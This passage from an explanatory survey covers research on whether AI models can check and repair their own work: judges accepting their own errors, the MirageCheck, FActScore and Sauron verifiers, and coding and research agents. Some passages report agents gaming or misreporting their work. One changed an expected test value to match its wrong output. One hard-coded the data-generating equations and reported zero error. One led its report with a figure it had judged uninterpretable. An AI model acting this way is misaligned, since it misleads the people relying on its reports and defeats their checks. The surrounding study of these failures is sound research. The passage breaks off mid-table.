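The researchers then had each model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's mistakes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the judge's own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' mistakes would accept 70% to 89% of its own.

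Self-attribution bias can't easily explain this, because the judges weren't told who had written the answer. A general preference for the model's own answers explains part of it. In another test, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, judges were more likely to accept their own answers than other models' answers, by about 10 percentage points when the answers were right and about 18 when they were wrong. Jin and colleagues don't claim to know why the gap was larger for wrong answers, but one obvious possibility is that the judge repeats the mistake it made when answering.

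When the model answered the questions again with the proposed answers hidden, 79.0% of the errors recurred in the same or a compatible form. In a separate sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the second attempts were correct. More of the second attempts should have been correct if seeing the first answer had been the main problem.

They also replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same collection. The judges still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. About a third of the acceptances disappeared, so the judges did use the image to some extent, but it barely helped them separate right answers from wrong ones. The test is imperfect because the most similar image may show the same condition. Marking the relevant region of the original image did not clearly help either, since it lowered acceptance of wrong answers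 by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4.

One of their smaller experiments gave five models the deciding fact in words. Each of the forty images had a box around one structure, and the models judged proposed answers about whether the box's centre lay to the left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. Half of the proposed answers were right.

| Extra fact in the prompt | Correct verdicts, all attempts | Correct verdicts, usable replies |
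|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 55% |
| The coordinate that does not matter | 44% | 53% |
| The coordinate that settles the question | 57% | 60% |

A judge with the right coordinate only has to compare one number with the midpoint, yet 40% of the usable verdicts were wrong. The models had not written these answers, so authorship did not cause the errors. A current leading model would probably do much better, but the experiment shows that a one-step verdict can fail even when the judge has the fact it needs.

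Another result suggests that some judges hardly test the proposed answer. For each of 255 answers that Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted, the researchers gave it a different answer to the same question about the same image. It accepted both answers in 187 cases. In 68 of the pairs, one answer was yes and the other was no, and it accepted both in 63 of these.

### A test that separates two answers

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy, MirageCheck, which makes the model look for a detail that would be different if its answer were wrong. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted.

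In an invented example, a model must say what caused a pale area low in one lung on a chest X-ray. It answers "fluid around the lung" and accepts that answer when checking its work, but the correct answer is pneumonia, an infection inside the lung. The procedure has three stages.

1. **Contrast.** In a fresh context, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time it says "pneumonia". Another call sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them: is the lower outer corner of the lung sharp or blunted? Fluid tends to collect there and blunt the corner, while pneumonia often leaves it sharp.
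2. **Measure.** A new call sees the image and this question, but neither answer. It reports that the corner is sharp.
3. **Bind.** A final call sees this report and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the report supports, which is pneumonia. Because this is not the original answer, the system withdraws its acceptance.

The second answer is not a vote against the first. If the corner had been blunted, the original answer would have stood.

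The table shows averages over the six models. The rate for rejected right answers follows from the other two figures in each row.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| Answer again without seeing the first answer, then compare | 89.9% | 5.6% | 52.2% |
| Describe the relevant findings, then judge the answer | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
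| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 points lower than that of the best competing method, which describes the findings first. The paper's results by collection imply a difference of 19.4 points, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Much of the improvement came with a loss of correct answers, since MirageCheck rejected over a third of them. Its balanced accuracy was 59.8%, which is higher than the other methods' but still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

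MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer. On two of the collections, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine plain verdicts, which takes about as many calls, accepted 76%. This comparison covers only the 46% of cases in which every method gave a usable verdict.

Having a specific detail to look for seems to matter more than hiding the answers. In tests on part of one collection, removing the contrast stage raised false acceptance from 53% to 72%. Letting the observing call see the two answers raised it by only 3 points. Revealing the original answer in the final stage raised it by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

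MirageCheck is weakest when the second attempt repeats the first mistake, because there is then no disagreement to turn into a test. It also does more to keep accuracy from falling than to raise it. When the models revised their answers over five rounds using plain verdicts as feedback, their average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck's verdicts, it ended at 41.3%.

For the refund message, the competing answers are "the refund went through" and "the refund is still pending", and the question "What does the status field contain?" distinguishes them. A model call given only this question and the record has little opportunity to repeat the agent's mistake.

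### Checking claim by claim

A different way to split a check is to divide the text itself. *FActScore* (2023) established this approach for measuring the accuracy of long texts. It breaks a text into single pieces of information, or atomic facts, and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. If A is the set of atomic facts in a text y, the score is

f(y) = (number of facts in A that the source supports) / (number of facts in A).

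The refund message would score 3/4. This score is useful for comparing writers, but a gate needs a stricter rule, because a message that is wrong only about whether the customer has been paid is still wrong. The score also rests on assumptions listed in *OpenFActScore* (2025): nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption does not hold for the refund message, where the status matters far more than the day.

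A model can raise its FActScore by writing less, since the score does not penalise omissions. SAFE, a later system, addressed this by setting a target number of facts, as Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) describe in *TriQua*. Before checking a claim, SAFE also replaced pronouns and vague references, so "it went through" would become "the refund for the lamp went through".

Splitting a check into steps does not always make the verdict more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking a claim's atomic facts instead of the whole claim barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that checking a whole mathematical solution at once remains a strong baseline, though its limits become clearer when the solution is long and its parts depend on one another.

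*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. On one collection, splitting raised F1 (a score out of 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms) by 0.06 when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. When every smaller claim came with the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference there and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another collection. Splitting therefore seems to help mainly when it changes which evidence the judge looks at, and there is much more room for that in a log of fifty tool calls than in a one-line order record.

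There is also a mathematical argument for splitting, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out for a person checking a long proof. Suppose a false claim has to pass n checks, and check i passes it with probability at most qᵢ, even after the earlier checks have missed the error. The chance that it passes all of them is then at most

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If a claim must pass three checks whose errors are independent, and each check misses 40% of false claims, only 6.4% of false claims pass all three. But true claims must also pass every check, so if each check passes 95% of them, only about 86% pass all three.

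Self-checks often don't meet the condition the formula relies on. If a model misreads an image in the same way each time, checking again adds little, which may be why the vote over nine verdicts did so badly. Splitting a message into claims does not give the full benefit either. A check of the amount can't detect that the payment is still pending, so the chance of missing that error depends almost entirely on the check of the payment status.

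### Longer reasoning and separate calls

A model can also work through the steps in a single call by reasoning before it replies. This lets it compare claims with evidence, but it still sees the whole prompt, including the proposed answer, as it does so. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o worse at following randomly swapped references on some datasets, and a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce Claude Sonnet 4's self-attribution bias. Separate calls can receive different information, so the call that reads the evidence need not include the proposed answer.

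*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used reviewers' comments on scientific papers to compare longer reasoning with separate calls. One reviewer had complained that a technique was tested only on Gopher, a model that is not publicly available, but an appendix of the reviewed paper reported results with a publicly available model.

In the one-call version, GPT-5.5 reads the paper and the comment and estimates the probability that the comment is correct. In the split version, GPT-5.5 is given only the comment and rewrites it as up to six explicit premises, such as "The paper tests the technique only on Gopher". Jev, a cheap model that returns only the probability that a statement is true according to a given text, then checks each premise against the paper. The comment's score is the lowest probability among its premises. The table shows the results for reviews of papers on language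 processing, with costs relative to the one-call check with medium reasoning.

| Check | GPT-5.5's reasoning | AUROC | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | None | 0.493 | 50% |
| One call | Medium | 0.632 | 100% |
| Split | None | 0.631 | 25% |
| Split | Medium | 0.630 | 51% |

Without reasoning, the one-call check was no better than guessing. Either adding reasoning or splitting the check into steps raised AUROC to about 0.63, and doing both gave no further gain. Reasoning helped less in the other two fields, raising the one-call AUROC from 0.665 to 0.669 for machine learning papers and from 0.637 to 0.678 for natural science papers.

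The split version is cheaper because the expensive model never reads the paper. When GPT-5.5 also checked the premises, accuracy did not improve, and the pipeline cost 3.1 times as much as the one-call check.

Giving GPT-5.5 all the comments from a review in one call also saved money. Without reasoning, it reached 0.678 at 8% of the reference cost. The split version reached 0.690 when it also processed the comments together, but it cost more than twice as much, and the difference could be due to chance. Combining the two rankings gave the best result, 0.715, which suggests that the two methods make partly different mistakes.

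All of these scores are low, given that the judges had the full paper. The task is hard because expert reviewers made the errors, and some of the labels are doubtful. Annotators thought the labels were questionable for 40% of the sampled errors that the split version missed in language-processing reviews.

### Verifiers that gather their own evidence

Newer systems give the judge tools so that it can look for evidence instead of relying on its prompt. An early example, *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025), solves a problem again with a Python interpreter, a search engine or a logic solver, and compares the result with the proposed answer. This is still re-solving, but doing the calculations with a tool avoids the model's own arithmetic mistakes. With GPT-4o both answering and checking, accuracy at judging solutions to competition mathematics rose from 75% with a single prompt to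 85%. On HotpotQA, which needs facts from several sources, it rose only from 56% to 61%.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a verifier called Sauron for agents that do long office-style tasks. In their example, an agent updates a spending report and replies that it is done. One requirement is that the report's Amazon total match the account data.

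Sauron's investigator, a model with search tools, finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the log of what the agent retrieved. It submits each finding as a claim with the location of its source. A program checks exact values against that source. If a claim needs interpretation, such as whether a passage attributes overspending to one-off purchases, a separate model call checks it using only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron can rule a requirement met only when claims that passed these checks support that verdict.

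The researchers tested Sauron on 2,586 human-labeled requirements from 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 for $298. Gandalf, the strongest competing verifier, reached 0.92 for $388, and Autorubric, which read only the agent's response, reached 0.65 for $76.

They also planted faults, including false claims of success, in other runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one.

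| Verifier | Faulty runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, response only | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| Autorubric with the full log | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf with the full log | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |

Most of Sauron's accuracy comes from reading the right evidence. Without access to the log, its F1 fell by 0.15 in a smaller test. Without the independent check of claims, F1 fell by only 0.03 and the cost by 40%. Putting the entire log in the prompt instead of searching it raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost.

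The savings depend on the task. On TRAIL, a collection of agent logs in which the judge has to find and classify every error, Sauron was more accurate than the alternatives but cost about twice as much, because ruling out an error can mean reading the whole log. In these main results, GPT-5.6 Sol graded another model's work, so they don't show how well a model judges its own.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the check among six roles that see different information. One role lists the agent's claims before any checks run. Another writes the conditions for success without reading the agent's report, using only the task and the starting state, so the agent can't redefine what it had to do. Other roles criticise the conditions, propose tests, run them and review the results. An ordinary program, not a model, combines the outcomes, and a test that can't run never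 counts as a pass. For the refund, the second role would write "the payment has completed" as a condition without seeing the message.

Sun and colleagues used this system to pick the best of five recorded attempts at command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, it succeeded on 30. A method that scores the text of each run succeeded on 24 with the same model, and the best published version of that method succeeded on about 28. The comparison may favour the new system somewhat, because a task counted as a success if a passing attempt tied for first place, and a system with only five possible verdicts is likely to produce ties.

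They also attached the verifier to a working agent, with GPT-5.6 Luna in both roles. With the verifier, the agent solved 11 of 12 research-level mathematics problems, up from 8; 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63; and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. On one mathematics problem, the agent first gave the same wrong value as it had without the verifier. The value was too close to the correct one for a numerical check to tell them apart, but the verifier refuted it by analysis, and the agent corrected it. A model can therefore catch its own mistake if the check uses a different method from the original work. Runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and the agent without it did not get the same amount of extra computation, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

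### Where splitting fails

Splitting a text into separate claims can remove details that determine whether a claim is true. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. One system extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as a separate fact, without the year or the exclusion. A judge could then reject it because a source that includes the overseas departments gives a higher figure. But if a system keeps the sentence whole, one wrong detail makes the entire claim count as false. TriQua keeps the main fact together with its qualifiers but marks each part separately. Its scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of a system that keeps the details in one sentence. For the main model tested, TriQua's average error was 0.082, compared with 0.090 for the other system.

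In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that splitting "A because B" into two claims can hide an error when A and B are each plausible but the link between them is wrong. They took 276 medical answers that physicians had checked fact by fact, then grouped related facts into short passages, such as a laboratory value with its normal range. GPT-5.4 judged the single facts and the grouped passages using only what it had learned in training. Its F1 score for finding false claims was 0.321 on the single facts and 0.431 on the passages.

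Weaker judges did not always benefit from grouping facts. When a model did the grouping instead of people, GPT-5.4 still scored 0.429, but Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.316 on single facts to 0.235. Grouping reduces the number of verdicts, but the extra call to form the groups can cancel the saving. The whole process cost 19% more than checking single facts when GPT-5.4 did the splitting and grouping, and 34% less when a small open model did.

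The model that extracts the claims can also change them, which can lead a judge to correctly reject a claim that nobody made. Song and colleagues traced 58% of the sampled false alarms in language-processing reviews to this step, where an extracted premise added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer had written. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into smaller questions made verdicts less accurate, mainly because some of the questions led the model's reasoning toward side issues.

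Explicit requirements can make a judge too literal. Sauron and the human annotators disagreed on 65 verdicts, 48 of them because Sauron read a requirement more strictly. In Agent-as-a-Verifier, two of the six failures occurred because the verifier read one clause too literally and ruled out the only attempt that had passed. Two others occurred because the verifier relied on the state the agent had left behind, and in the last two the decisive tests could not run.

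A text can be misleading even when the verdict on every part is correct. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses some of the context lost in splitting by scoring each piece of evidence against the full claim. It treats omissions as a separate problem, in which evidence supports a claim until one learns what the evidence leaves out. If the shop's agent writes, "We approved your refund on Tuesday and sent it to your bank," the record may confirm both statements. But if the bank returned the payment on Wednesday, the customer still has no money, and checking the two statements won't reveal that.

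## Agents that test and repair their own work

An agent that writes software can create new evidence by running its program and reading the result, whereas a model that judges an X-ray or a research paper has only what it is given. An error message doesn't depend on the model's beliefs, and the agent can get one without a correct answer in its prompt. Self-checking should therefore work well for such agents, provided they run the right tests, read the results correctly and act on them.

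### Replaying the first complete solution

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each model attempted every task three times. An agent's log shows what its checks reported, but not whether the solution was right when each check ran. The final grade doesn't show this either, because the agent may have changed the solution after the check.

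Three model judges therefore read each log and marked the first point at which the agent had a complete solution it could have submitted, whether right or wrong. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official test, which the agent had not seen. For each run, they could tell whether the first solution was right, whether the agent's own checks exposed an error in it, and whether the final solution was right. The replay worked in 98% of attempts, but the judges' labels were less reliable. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, individual judges' labels were right 77% to 87% of the time.

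In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first complete proof applied an assumption in the wrong direction, and the official test rejected it on replay. The agent had meanwhile run the proof checker itself and found an error on line 13. It corrected that step, ran the checker again and passed the official test.

The table shows averages over the ten models.

| Measure | Average |
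|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Right solutions that passed the checks | 90.3% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.7% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.5% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

The agents checked almost everything, although their basic instructions did not tell them to test their work. However, the study's definition of a check was broad enough to include confirming that a file existed, and the solution passed if it did. The refund agent could pass a similar check by confirming that its call to the refund tool had returned no error, but this would not show whether the customer had been paid.

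The definition of an exposed error was also generous, because the judges recorded one whenever a command's output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first. The 61.4% is therefore the share of wrong solutions whose errors became visible, and agents may have recognised fewer.

### What a passed check is worth

About half of the solutions that passed were right, which sounds as if passing meant nothing. But only 31.9% of the first solutions were right to begin with, so a pass did raise the chance considerably. The size of the effect is easiest to see in odds, which are the chance that a solution is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by

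P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong) = 0.9025 / (1 − 0.6143) = 0.9025 / 0.3857 ≈ 2.34.

This calculation treats checks that gave no usable result, fewer than 1% of the total, as passes. If 31% of solutions start out right, the odds that a given solution is right are 0.31/0.69, or 0.45. A pass raises those odds to 1.05, a chance of about 51%. If 80% start out right, a pass raises the odds from 4 to 9.4, a chance of about 90%.

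Likewise, an error signal multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by 0.6143/0.0975, or about 6.3.

| Solutions right before the check | Passed solutions that are right | Solutions with an error signal that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 51% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 61% |

The agents' error signals are highly reliable largely because the tasks are hard. On work that is usually right, about four in ten of the errors flagged by the same checks would be false alarms. A pass would be much more trustworthy, but one in ten passed solutions would still be wrong, and such errors can accumulate over a pipeline.

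These calculations are only approximate because they combine averages over ten models. Starting from the actual average of 31.9%, the formula gives 52% instead of the reported 51.5%. The calculations also assume that the checks would be equally good at every level of difficulty, but the results for individual models suggest otherwise.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions caught | Passed solutions right | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution right |
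|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors. A pass multiplied the odds that a solution was right by about 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B but only about 1.8 for GPT-5.5. One likely reason, which Luo and colleagues did not test, is that a weak model writes programs that crash as soon as they run, while a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtler. GPT-5.5's passed solutions were still more than twice as likely to be right as Qwen3.5-9B's, because so many more of its solutions were right in the first place.

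Agents sometimes fixed errors that they had missed at first. The classification covers only the checks that each agent ran before its first revision, and many agents kept working after that. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved by 36.5 points between its first and final solutions. Multiplying its shares of wrong solutions, caught errors and successful repairs explains only about 20 of those points. Most of the rest presumably came from errors that the first checks missed and the agent fixed later.

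### Why wrong code passes its author's tests

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, looked more closely at what agents test. Their 17 tasks involve finite element analysis, which predicts how an object bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations for each. A finite element program can run without crashing and still produce plausible numbers that are wrong.

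Six models worked on the tasks in two agent frameworks. The simpler framework accepted a submission only if the agent's last code run had finished without an error, but 146 of its 501 submissions still failed the independent evaluation. The other framework produced 103 failed submissions. Model judges classified what had gone wrong with the agents' own checks in all 249 failures, and a failure could belong to several categories.

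| Problem with the checks | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a simulation only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Relied on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and similar properties as confirmation that its equations were right |
| Shared an error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in its code and its expected results |
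| Adjusted to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong result |
| Did not cover the last change | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited its code after the tests passed and introduced an error |
| Were too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin so wide that an answer of zero would have passed |

Most of these agents ran real tests and read the results correctly, but the tests were too narrow or too general to reveal the error. A test based on the same misunderstanding as the code provides little evidence that the code is correct. Kimi K3 had the right answer available but overrode it when it changed its expected value, much as some judges override a reference answer that contradicts their stored belief.

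The shares come only from failed submissions. Successful agents may have written equally narrow tests but had no error to miss, so the figures don't measure how much a narrow test raises the risk of failure. The classification also involved a lot of judgment. The three initial judges gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and another model decided the rest.

Writing good tests also appears to be a partly separate skill from writing good code. In another experiment, 15 models wrote code and tests in one attempt without running anything. A test counted as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected programs with known faults. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on code and 82.6% on tests.

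Hamdi and colleagues then paired these two models, with one writing the code and the other testing it. The tester saw the task specification and could run the program but couldn't read its source code, and it had to approve the program before it was accepted. In one case, Fable's program agreed almost perfectly with a known solution for a uniform deformation, but Astra found failures with other loads and shapes. Astra also found that shifting the whole boundary by the same amount moved an interior point incorrectly. Fable found and corrected two errors, and the program then passed both Astra's 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

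When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 75 when they swapped roles. The estimated chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed was 88.8% for the better arrangement, compared with 79.4% for Fable and 68.8% for Astra when each wrote code in a single attempt. Neither model could run its code in those single attempts, so the improvement combines the benefit of a separate tester with the benefit of running code.

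Research agents make similar mistakes over longer projects. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 attempts at 100 scientific tasks, from the initial idea to the final report. A model judge found circular validation or reliance on shortcuts in 69.0% of them. One agent was supposed to use noisy observations to learn how a system changes. Instead, it wrote the equations that had generated the data into its program and reported a forecasting error of zero.

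Other agents ran informative calculations but misread the results. One was studying whether voltage measurements could reveal one kind of battery wear. In its simulation, the wear was practically undetectable, although a published paper had detected it. The agent presented this as a critical finding, but a tenfold unit error had caused the result. Such a large conflict with published work should have made the agent check its own code first.

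### Predicting success from the code alone

An agent that can't run tests can still estimate whether its work is right, and a pipeline might use that estimate to decide what to send to a person. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks that required changing existing software. Another instance of the same model, which could read the files but not run code, then estimated the chance of success.

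The researchers collected estimates before the work began, during it, and after the patch was complete. In another version, they told the model to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
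| Average prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their predictions barely separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, was lower for every model after it saw the finished patch than before it started work, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. A convincing patch may distract the model from the difficulty of the task. On one task, a model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

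The estimates made during the work looked more cautious but were no more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly further in runs that later succeeded than in runs that failed.

Agents gave the most realistic estimates of a patch's chance of success when they looked for bugs, but those estimates were not always better at distinguishing good patches from bad. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for both, which a simple numerical correction could have done too. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad patches, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. In one case, a patch that added a missing field to a search failed because a later step still dropped the field. An agent doing a standard review had given the patch an 85% chance of success, while an agent looking for bugs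 noticed the problem and gave it 25%.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether authorship explained the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, both GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's. Each model overestimated its own patches and the other's.

Being able to run commands probably makes a large difference. AUROC equals balanced accuracy when the verdict is pass or fail, so the averages reported by Luo and colleagues give an AUROC of (0.9025 + 0.6143)/2, or about 0.76. The three models that could only read the finished patch scored 0.51 to 0.58. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different tasks and the command-line experiment used mostly newer models.

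### Finding an error without correcting it

Even when a check exposed an error, the agents in the command-line experiment ended with a correct solution only 49.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B to 75.7% for GLM-5.2. In some of the failures, the agent may never have noticed the error, since the judges' definition of an exposed error allowed for that. In others, the agent may have fixed one fault and left another, since a solution counted as repaired only if it passed the entire official test.

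Across the ten models, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98. This is expected, because repairs add directly to final accuracy and more capable models tend to be better at both. But repair does seem to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones more than detection does, since the strongest models caught fewer of their errors but fixed many more of those they caught.

Fei and colleagues studied research agents over 800 attempts. In 82.5% of them, the model judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw in its own work but delivered the report without correcting it. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network, and reported that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent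 itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In its self-review, the agent wrote that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or compared the simple method with an even simpler forecast, but it did neither and opened its summary with the 22.4% figure.

The fifth premise, that the comparison settles the verdict, clearly fails here. The agent drew the right conclusion from the right evidence, but that conclusion had no effect on the report.

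The 82.5% may be too high. The judge was instructed to find 25 to 40 separate issues in each attempt, which encourages finding fault. In a sample of 50 attempts, about 85% of the failures the judge reported matched those human experts found. But Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of categories that includes uncorrected flaws, because recognising them takes more interpretation. An agent may also have mentioned a limitation that did not require a new analysis.

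When reviewing their own work, agents very rarely made the opposite error of inventing a flaw. The judge found only three such attempts, all borderline. This fits the command-line results, in which error signals were usually right. An agent's report of a serious problem in its own work therefore deserves attention.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

A vague diagnosis may keep an agent from correcting its work, but the models in *Feedback Friction* resisted even feedback that GPT-4.1 mini wrote from the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. Each model had up to ten rounds and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

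The researchers estimated the accuracy that each model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The models improved mostly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below this estimate. Even the best model remained 15 to 25 points short on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions.

The researchers also used another model to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. The other model attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the collection and on whether Claude used extended reasoning. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. The 100% figures may represent very few problems, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions.

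The feedback was supposed to avoid revealing the answer to the models, and a program replaced the complete answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared. Hiding the answer makes the experiment harder than a refund check, where the record shows the status. A model could learn exactly which step was wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. In one task, models had to multiply numbers using unfamiliar rules based on hexadecimal arithmetic, which counts in sixteens. None got more than 20% right after ten rounds. The low scores seem to reflect a lack of skill more than resistance to correction.

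Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for multiple-choice questions. With four options and ten rounds, a model could reach the right answer just by crossing off each option the feedback rejected. Instead, the models often returned to the same one or two choices.

*Feedback Friction* looked for several possible causes of the resistance:

- **Confidence.** Models that assigned high probabilities to their first answers were not less likely to correct them.
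- **Familiarity.** The popularity of a question's subject or answer, measured by Wikipedia page views, had no consistent relationship with improvement.
- **Complexity.** Problems that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
- **Particular questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so the resistance did not come from a shared set of especially hard ones.

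These tests make simple explanations less likely, but they measure only correlations, so the cause is still unknown. Making the models' answers more random didn't help much. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

Newer evidence is more favourable. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model insert small errors, such as reversing a condition in a piece of code. Two models then revised the faulty answers with and without simulated user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

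The task was easier than the one in *Feedback Friction*, where models had to solve problems they had already failed to solve. Here they only had to edit a passage. Each error was a small change to an otherwise good answer, and some of the feedback could state the correction directly. A refund agent that corrects "has gone through" to "is pending" is making a similar edit, so these results are probably a better guide to simple factual corrections than those in *Feedback Friction*.

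Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models have more trouble judging corrections they couldn't have made themselves. Gemini 3 Flash compared two of Qwen's revisions, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose the right one 87.7% of the time on errors it had fixed without feedback, but 72.2% of the time on errors it had fixed only with feedback. This makes self-repair harder, because a model is less able to recognise a successful repair of the errors it most needs help with.

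### Evidence that testing and repair help

Although the command-line agents missed some errors, continuing to work after their first complete solution raised their accuracy by an average of 25.4 percentage points, from 31.9% to 57.3%. Every model gained at least 14.6 points. Self-checking can therefore be worth doing even if it doesn't reliably show that an individual solution is right.

The finite element results show a similar but more variable benefit. When Hamdi and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Flash run and revise its code in the simpler framework, its success rate doubled from 32.9% to 65.9%. Across the 102 combinations of the six models and 17 tasks, this framework raised the success rate in 41 and lowered it in 12.

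Luo and colleagues also found that training can improve the process. In their method, a smaller "student" model works on a task until it has a complete solution. A stronger "teacher", GLM-5.2, then takes over, with instructions to test the solution against the original requirements, repair any faults and test it again. The researchers kept only the runs that ended with a correct solution, removed the extra instructions and trained the student to imitate the teacher's part of each run.

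They compared this with the usual approach, in which the student learns from runs the teacher carried out from start to finish. Both approaches used the same tasks, and each student trained on about 7,500 examples.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on complete teacher runs | Trained on the teacher's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
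| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

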